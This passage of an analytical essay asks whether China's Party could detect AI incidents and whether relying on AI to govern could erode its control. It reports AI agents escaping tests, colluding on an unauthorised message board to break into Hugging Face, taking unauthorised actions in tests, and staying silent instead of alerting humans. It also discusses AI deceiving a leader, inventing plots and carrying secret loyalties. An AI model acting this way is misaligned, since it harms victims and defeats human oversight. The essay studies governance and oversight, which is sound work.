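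Yet the fullest account of one nuclear problem came only after outsiders prompted it. In June 2021, CNN reported that Framatome, the French designer of the reactors at Taishan in southern China, had warned the US government of an "imminent radiological threat" there. The Chinese regulator said only after this report that about five fuel rods were damaged. The operator shut the reactor down the next month. No serious release occurred, so the plant's engineers may have judged the risk correctly, but the public would have known less about it without Framatome's warning.

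One of Drexel and Kelley's examples is mixed. After two high-speed trains collided near Wenzhou in 2011 and killed 40 people, workers buried some of the wreckage, and Chinese internet users were furious. Drexel and Kelley say the reforms that followed had limited effects on public safety. But a State Council inquiry blamed flaws in the signalling equipment and called for the punishment of 54 people, and the railways cut train speeds. The high-speed network, already the longest in the world, has since grown several times longer without another collision on that scale.

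The Wenzhou case suggests that a country can hide an accident from its citizens and still let its engineers learn from it. This weakens the argument from disaster amnesia, since designers and regulators are the people who need the facts for technical safety, but it doesn't weaken the argument about officials. The engineers could learn from Wenzhou because a train crash that killed 40 people was unmistakable. Mines and reactors also fail visibly, but a model can copy itself without any visible sign.

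### Reporting within hours

Beijing has tried to make concealment harder in cybersecurity, the field closest to AI. Under CAC rules in force since 1 November 2025, operators of critical infrastructure must report a serious cybersecurity incident to their supervising department and the police within one hour. Most other companies must tell the CAC's provincial office within four hours, and that office must pass the most serious cases to Beijing within an hour. A company that hides an incident faces heavier punishment if serious harm follows, while one that reported promptly and took reasonable precautions may get a lighter penalty or none.

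This is the better of the two responses compared above because it makes the consequences of hiding an accident worse and those of admitting one milder. It also cuts out several levels of reporting. On paper, Beijing could learn of a serious break-in five hours after the company did.

Whether the rules would cover an escaped AI depends on how much damage it did. They apply to software faults as well as attacks, so an agent that wrecked a payment system would count. But the thresholds measure harm, such as leaking the data of more than a million people or causing direct losses above 5 million yuan. An agent that escaped, copied itself and did nothing else would probably fall below them, as would the behaviour of ROME, Alibaba's agent. A system that counts only losses leaves out such near misses, which safety engineers value because they come before the harm.

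Like all reporting rules, these can only reveal what a company already knows. The reports also go to the state, and although the CAC may warn other companies, it doesn't have to tell the public. Early in the COVID-19 outbreak, authorities in Wuhan reprimanded doctors who had warned others about the virus.

### What American companies keep back

American AI companies don't disclose everything either, which complicates the comparison with the United States. In August 2026 Anthropic published a redacted version of its *Risk Report* (2026), in which it argued that the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misbehaviour was low. It kept a fuller version internally and let METR, the American evaluation group, read it.

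Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed with the report's conclusion as their best guess, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to do great harm. They had much less confidence in the company's safeguards and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples left out of the public version led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested. Anyone who read only the public report would have been too reassured, as a minister can be by a province's figures.

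Anthropic could have vetoed the review or cut any part of it, but did neither. In mid-October it agreed to give six METR staff much deeper access, with nearly the same use of its internal systems as its own risk team, and gave up any veto over their analysis, according to the Japanese news report *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (春夏冬, 2026). It kept the right to remove confidential information, and used it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), on how far AI was speeding up the company's own research, says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to avoid helping other developers go faster.

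That reason may be sincere, and a safety advocate might share it. But the subject was AI that speeds up AI research, where outsiders most need to know how far development has gone. In a companion paper, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that Anthropic's models as of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but also thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's own early warning threshold.

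METR could at least say what kind of evidence was missing, so readers know roughly where the gap is and who created it. Readers of a Chinese provincial report generally lack this information. Anthropic also included some damaging facts in the public report itself. *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary by Mowshowitz (2026), lists a case in which agents without monitoring or restrictions had access to sensitive resources.

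All of this depends on the company's consent, though. No federal law obliged Anthropic to let METR in, and a company in more trouble might have refused. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), four American companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI) and no Chinese ones took part in a pilot assessment it ran early in 2026.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped a test and broke into Hugging Face's servers, the closest thing so far to the event the control argument is about. Hugging Face was an independent company that had to answer to its own customers and began its own analysis, so OpenAI could hardly have kept the intrusion secret.

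OpenAI then let outsiders investigate. Two METR staff and a contractor from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, wrote METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), published on 26 August. They found that the agents had coordinated the attack over several days on an unauthorised message board. InfoQ's *Independent Investigation of Hugging Face Incident Reveals How Agents Collaborated and Behaved* (2026) adds that the investigators had six days on site, and that about 700 agents took part although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another.

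The American system did not catch the problem early. *AI Agents Infiltrated Hugging Face Months Before Hack* (Cross, 2026), a report on a small AI news site, dates the first probing of Hugging Face to 13 May, two months before the main attack, and says the company had to rebuild about a third of its systems. According to *The Hugging Face Incident*, an explainer based on METR's data, three agents raised the possibility of alerting a human in their recorded reasoning, but no agent tried. A developer cannot count on its AI systems to report one another, just as Beijing cannot count on its officials to do so.

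A company can fail to notice a serious incident without hiding anything. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains how Anthropic found four break-ins by its Claude models. The company searched about 141,000 transcripts and disclosed three cases on 30 July, but missed a fourth that dated from January. It found that one in August, about seven months after it happened, because it was gathering transcripts to share with METR, an outside organisation. A wider search of 481 million transcripts found no others as serious.

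On 4 August the British government's AI Security Institute reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions affecting real people and organisations in nine of its 43 test runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). Anthropic, a leading American AI company and the model's developer, responded with its own study in October.

| Case | Who found it | How the public learned | What stayed private |
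|---|---|---|---|
| Weak monitoring at Anthropic | Jurkovic and colleagues, from the internal report | A review that Anthropic could have vetoed | The examples themselves |
| AI speeding up Anthropic's research | METR, with access to internal data | An assessment with cuts | Most of the best evidence |
| Hugging Face intrusion | The victim and OpenAI; METR and a Redwood contractor investigated | Reports within weeks | The earlier probing, for months |
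| Claude in British tests | The British institute | The institute's report | |
| ROME | Alibaba's own alarms | The developers' paper | Unknown |

### Would a Chinese escape become public?

ROME belongs in the table because it is a partial answer to Drexel and Kelley. Chinese researchers described their agent's misbehaviour in a paper that foreigners could read, and nobody seems to have punished them for it. Chinese laboratories publish a great deal, and an odd result reflects well on the researchers who report it. But the incident embarrassed nobody important and harmed no outsider. Researchers also publish papers when they are ready, so a paper would not help in an emergency.

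In China, as elsewhere, the public finds out about a failure when outsiders can see it. When robotaxis froze in Wuhan in March 2026, passengers stuck on an elevated road could report it by phone, and it became national news within a day. Six years earlier, officials in the same city had hidden an epidemic.

If a Chinese laboratory's agents caused an incident like the one at Hugging Face, whether the public learned of it would depend on who the victim was. A foreign company would announce the break-in, whatever Beijing wanted. Outsiders likewise revealed that Moonshot's Kimi K3 had left a test environment built by the British institute. If the victim were a Chinese state bank, both it and the laboratory would answer to the Party. The bank would probably tell the authorities within hours, as the rules require, and the authorities would decide what anyone else could know. A publicly traded American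 bank, by contrast, must disclose a cyber incident within four business days of judging it material to investors, and its customers can sue.

In that domestic case, the leadership would know what had happened but the public would not. This weakens the control argument less than it might seem, because the argument is about what Party leaders fear and do. The secrecy would harm others who could have used the information, such as a laboratory in another city running a similar agent, or a foreign government wondering whether strange network traffic from China was an attack.

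The worst case for Beijing is an incident that nobody outside the laboratory notices, and the evidence from the death ceilings applies directly to it. An agent misbehaves, a few people know, and reporting it would hurt them more than staying silent. American laboratories face the same temptation, but rival researchers, reporters, evaluators such as METR, and staff who can resign and talk may expose an incident. California has also required large developers to report critical safety incidents to the state since January 2026, normally within 15 days. These checks are patchy, but they make a hidden incident more likely to come out, and whether managers hide one depends mostly on the chance of discovery.

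China gets some of the benefit of American openness. TC260 took its cases of disobedient models from industry reports, and the *Qiushi* website had an article on the Hugging Face break-in within the month. No Chinese official loses his post over an accident at OpenAI, so officials have no reason to hide it from the leadership. As long as the Americans are ahead and keep publishing, the leadership can learn about runaway AI from their accidents. This is a good reason to doubt that censorship will leave Beijing ignorant, but it would no longer hold if American companies redacted more, or if something went wrong first in a Chinese laboratory.

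Open weights also make dangers harder to hide, though Beijing may not have intended this. Anyone can test Kimi K3, so Moonshot is not the only judge of what its model does. If Beijing closed its best models for fear of losing control of them, it would also remove the one independent check on them that Chinese officials cannot stop.

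## How relying on AI to govern could weaken the Party's own control

The Party's leaders have a strong reason to want AI because some officials hide bad news from them. Software that checks subsidy payments against death records can find payments to dead people that a county would rather hide, and unlike an official, it has no promotion at stake. A party that puts control first is therefore likely to use AI to govern. If it comes to depend on AI, control could pass to the software, or to whoever runs it, even if no system escapes from a laboratory.

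### Why AI appeals to rulers who distrust their subordinates

Rulers need other people to carry out their orders, and those people can refuse. In May 1989 General Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops into Beijing against the protesters. The Party found other commanders and sent Xu to prison. In October 1976, a month after Mao Zedong's death, his successor was able to arrest the radical leaders around Mao's widow because the commander of the unit that guarded the Party's leaders was on his side.

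Unlike some police officers, face-recognition cameras have no personal ties to the people they watch. The Party can also use AI to monitor its own officials, which matters to Xi after years of purges. RSIS's *AI-Powered Anti-Corruption Drive*, a commentary from a Singapore research school, reports that 56 high-ranking officials came under investigation in 2024, a quarter more than the year before. Some faced accusations of disloyalty as well as bribery.

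Software has also seemed unlikely to form factions. That is less certain since OpenAI's agents worked together to break into Hugging Face.

### What the police bought after protests

In *AI-tocracy* (Quarterly Journal of Economics, 2023), Beraja, Kao and colleagues tested whether local police in China buy AI to keep control, and whether it works. They used a database of news reports to identify 9,267 protests, political demands and threats in China between 2014 and 2020, and matched these, prefecture by prefecture, with almost 3 million government contracts. About 28,000 of the contracts were between security agencies and face-recognition companies. One of these, from 2018, was for a police system in Heilongjiang province that would cover at least 30 million people.

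When unrest in a prefecture rose by one standard deviation (a measure of how much a figure usually varies), its police bought about 0.2 standard deviations more face-recognition AI in the next quarter.

It was harder to find out whether the purchases worked. Police buy most where they expect trouble, so a simple comparison could make AI look as if it caused protests. Beraja and colleagues therefore used the weather, which police can't influence. When people elsewhere in China are protesting, a thunderstorm may decide whether a local protest happens. Weather that favoured protest had about a quarter less effect on protests where the police's stock of AI was one standard deviation larger. Where police had bought both more AI and more cameras, the effect fell by half. AI bought by schools, hospitals and other civilian bodies made no clear difference, which suggests that police use of AI mattered,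 and not just having a modern local government.

The estimated reduction of a quarter is imprecise, and the data fit anything from almost no effect to a reduction of about half. The estimate is also based on events that journalists reported, so it does not show whether citizens were contented or frightened.

The companies gained too. Two years after its first police contract in a prefecture with recent unrest, a company had produced about ten more software products than it otherwise would have, an increase of 48.6%. Some were for commercial customers, such as shops. Its chance of starting to export tripled. Police contracts bring in money and may give companies data for training their software. So the regime's demand improved the technology, which in turn strengthened the regime. Beraja and colleagues do not think China's stability depends mainly on AI, or that its AI industry depends mainly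 on repression.

These results count against the simple argument that a party focused on control will avoid AI. They are much weaker evidence about frontier AI, because face-recognition software matches faces and doesn't make plans, so police who buy it run no risk of it escaping.

A smaller finding is that police departments hired fewer officers in the year after they bought AI, and a larger share of the recruits worked at desks. A city that did this for a decade would come to depend on the software, because few people would be left who could do the work if it failed or somebody turned it against the city.

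### What officials have handed over so far

By 2025 and 2026, anti-corruption work had become one of the main uses of AI inside the Chinese state. Zhejiang province links 153 government systems and runs more than 2,900 checking models on them. By August 2025 these had produced 198,000 red alerts, of which inspectors confirmed 73%, according to Ma Jiangbo's commentary *用AI查贪官* (2026), published on the news site ifeng. Most of the checks are rules that people wrote. In one case, a program compared records from different offices and found that a village official was drawing a public subsidy while claiming more than 50,000 yuan in unemployment benefit. Each office's records had looked correct on their own.

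Officials have also begun to use language models. In March 2025, inspectors in the north-eastern city of Suihua used DeepSeek's model to find three dead people who were still receiving old-age subsidies, according to RSIS. In Hefei, in Anhui province, a model reads the documents that companies submit for public contracts. Xinhua's *Across China* (2026) reports that the model found 456 matching passages and 44 shared typing errors in two supposedly independent bids for a sewer project, and that such alerts had helped the authorities solve 324 cases of collusion.

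The uses go well beyond corruption. *Research Report on Governance Modernization in the Digital Age*, by CAICT, a state research institute that also writes on AI safety, lists more than 50 large models used by provincial and local governments. Many of these governments want early warning of social unrest. Shenzhen's list of government AI projects includes a system to advise people in labour disputes and another to monitor the hearings. Shenzhen's intermediate court has used a language model since 2024 to help judges with tasks such as drafting judgments.

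The rules reserve final decisions for people. In October 2025, the CAC and the main planning agency issued the *Guidelines for the Deployment and Application of Artificial Intelligence Large Models* (2025), which suggest 13 uses for government offices, from answering the public's questions to disaster warnings, and limit the models to a "supportive" role. In February 2026, the planning agency and seven other agencies issued guidelines on using AI in public tenders, described in The Standard's *China enlists AI to sniff out corruption in public bidding*. The Supreme People's Court had already ruled in 2022 that AI may not decide cases in place of judges, however far the technology advances.

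| Area | What AI may do | What stays with people |
|---|---|---|
| Anti-corruption offices | Flag suspicious payments, bids and benefit claims | Opening a case, establishing an offence, punishment, referral to prosecutors |
| Public tenders | Check bids and watch the review committees | Enforcement, for which the AI's findings are a "reference" |
| Government offices | Draft, search, sort, predict and recommend | Anything beyond a "supportive" role |
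| Courts | Help with research and drafting | The judgment and responsibility for it |

Ma attributes the caution to the need for somebody to answer for each decision. Ma notes that officials have avoided the popular phrase "AI anti-corruption" because it would suggest that a machine finds people guilty. In June 2026 the Party's anti-corruption commission called for language models to be developed "steadily and prudently".

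The state also relies on AI less than the success stories imply. In Jingmen, a city in Hubei, 43 models flagged more than 3,900 suspicious entries, but only 85 leads, or about 2%, came from them, according to a Chinese article that Cowhig translated. Wang Lehang and Li Hongquan (2026), in a Chinese university journal, find that the technology often fails to become part of the work of inspection offices because digital rules clash with how the offices operate. Without the models, inspectors would be slower but could still do their jobs.

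### When people stop using their right to decide

A rule that people must make the decisions protects them only if they sometimes overrule the system, and their incentives may discourage that. Suppose an inspector loses 1 point of career standing for following an alert that proves false, because the system was at fault, but 10 points for dismissing one that proves true. The inspector then has reason to dismiss an alert only when more than 91% sure that it is wrong. In Zhejiang, where about 27% of alerts went unconfirmed, few would look that doubtful. An inspector could follow every alert and still formally comply with the rule.

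In Hefei, human experts accepted the model's findings in 91% of the 657 cases they reviewed, according to Xinhua. This could mean that the model is very good or that the experts are reluctant to contradict it. Hefei could test this by planting errors among the findings and counting how many the experts catch. The guidelines for government offices don't guarantee human review, since they list it as one of several possible safeguards, alongside automatic filters and checks by other models. The rule that users keep the final say over AI agents doesn't guarantee it either.

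Cowhig points out that the results depend on who controls the data and who decides what counts as abnormal. A provincial official who could change the definition of abnormal could protect friends and expose rivals. Beijing would again receive misleading reports, and they would seem more authoritative because a machine produced them.

### Harari's suspicious ruler

Yuval Noah Harari used to stress what AI offers dictators, warning in *Why Technology Favors Tyranny* (2018) that it could erase many of democracy's practical advantages. His 2024 book *Nexus* adds that dictators have more to fear from AI than they may realise. They rule partly by terror, and nobody can frighten or imprison a bot, according to SuperSummary's study guide to the book.

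Yuval Noah Harari's main argument is that an AI could gain control of a ruler. He writes in *Nexus* that the easiest way for an AI to seize power is by "ingratiating itself with some paranoid Tiberius", rather than by breaking out of a laboratory. Tiberius was a Roman emperor who withdrew to an island and let the commander of his guard control what news reached him.

Harari imagines a dictator whose security algorithm reports that his defence minister will have him killed within hours and requests permission to kill the minister first. The dictator cannot check the claim in time. If it is false and he gives the order, he kills a loyal minister, perhaps the one who would have warned him about the algorithm.

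The argument needs four premises:

1. One person can give such an order, and nobody can block it.
2. That person learns of threats mainly through the AI.
3. He is suspicious enough to act on a warning he cannot check.
4. The AI is able to deceive him, and its goals give it a reason to.

The fourth does not require an AI whose goal is to rule. A security system trained to find as many plots as possible could increase its count by inventing one. AI systems have already deceived their testers, as TC260 has noted, though misleading a national leader and his staff for months would be much harder.

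### Committees below, one man above

Xi does not govern in isolation. He sits on a Standing Committee of seven, and the army, the police, the MSS and the state's journalists all send reports upward through separate channels. Important documents pass through several offices before they reach him. An AI would have to mislead his aides as well as him, and avoid being caught by agencies that would gladly expose one another's mistakes. For now, the second premise therefore fails.

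The reply is much weaker against the first. Harari told Spotmedia, in *AI is not all good news for dictators*, that an AI which had learned to manipulate an American president might still face opposition from Congress, the Supreme Court, state governors and the media. The Party's approval chains, however, mostly let higher officials check lower ones, so fewer people can stop an order that starts higher up.

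Xi has made this more pronounced. The legislature abolished the limit on presidential terms in 2018, and his purges have removed senior people who might have contradicted him. In a July 2026 People's Daily article, the anti-corruption commission told its staff to defend Xi's position as the Party's core, carry out whatever the central leadership decides and root out "two-faced" members. An official who suggested that Xi's software had misled him would risk looking two-faced.

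The Party's committees protect Xi from depending on a single source, as long as the information they bring him does not all come from the same AI. If every ministry began writing its reports with the same few models, he might receive several reports that shared one error and take their agreement as confirmation.

In *Why China Will Rule AI*, Nathan Gardels (2026) draws the opposite lesson from the concentration of power. He argues that open societies have no authority able to impose control on AI, while the Party will block any threat to its dominance from superintelligent machines. Gardels and Harari disagree mainly about where the danger starts. A strong centre is an advantage if a laboratory in Shanghai builds something dangerous, since one order can close it, but a weakness if the person giving the orders has been deceived.

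The Party shows little sign of worrying about this. Chen's six risks include hostile forces using AI to mislead the public, but not an AI system misleading the leadership. In a 2026 essay that Cowhig also translated, the senior Party theorist Wang Weiguang argued that because humanity can create AI, it will surely be able to control it.

### Coups that need fewer people

The software might also follow orders perfectly but take them from the wrong person. *AI-enabled coups* (Davidson and co-authors, 2025) points out that anyone who seizes power needs the cooperation of many others, such as soldiers, officials and engineers. AI that could do their work would remove this check, so a very small group or even one person might succeed. The paper describes three ways this could happen. A leader could have AI systems built to be loyal to him personally. Someone could hide a secret loyalty in systems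 that the government then adopts. Or a few people could keep the most capable systems to themselves.

Davidson and co-authors are concerned about established democracies as much as dictatorships, but the danger is a particular problem for the Party because it controls its army through people, with political officers and Party committees in its units. These would be of little use against drones controlled by whoever held the codes, or by an engineer who had tampered with their training. The plotters of 1976 had to win over the commander of the bodyguard, but if the guard had been automated, they would have needed only his password.

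The general secretary could also use AI to usurp power, so AI that strengthens Xi's control may weaken the Party's. In 1987 Party elders forced out Hu Yaobang, who held the post Xi holds now. They could not have done so if Hu had commanded AI security forces that no one could persuade to disobey him.

### Why a regime might centralise AI and not slow it

A leader who fears that a rival will use AI against him could slow its development, but he would have to trust his rivals to slow down too. He could instead put the systems under people he trusts and deny everyone else access. This protects him sooner and lets him keep using AI to watch his rivals. An online commenter on Davidson and co-authors' report suggested, without fully endorsing the idea, that leaders worried about coups might install allies to run AI laboratories and even speed up the race with a foreign power.

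Chinese policy already favours centralised systems. Under the 2025 guidelines, provinces may run large models for the governments below them, while counties should in principle not build their own. The stated reasons, which any government might give, are to avoid waste and the security risks of a fragmented system. Centralisation also means that fewer people can tamper with the models, and it is compatible with the AI Plus drive to spread the technology.

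Centralising government on one AI system could make failures rarer but more widespread. If each of China's 31 mainland provincial-level governments ran its own independent system, and each system had a 1% chance a year of being corrupted by a plotter or by a fault in its training, at least one would fail in about 27% of years. Each failure would affect one province, and the other 30 could help to expose it. A single national system with the same 1% risk would fail in only 1% of years, but each failure would affect the whole country at once. The expected number of provinces affected is 0.31 a year in both cases.

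A leader worried about ambitious governors would choose a single AI system and guard it closely, while one worried about the AI itself would want several systems, built separately, and people who could check them without using any of them. The guidelines mention checking one model's answers against another's, but only to catch errors in ordinary office work. If Beijing required such checks for the security briefings that reach Xi, it would be guarding against the AI as well as disloyal officials.
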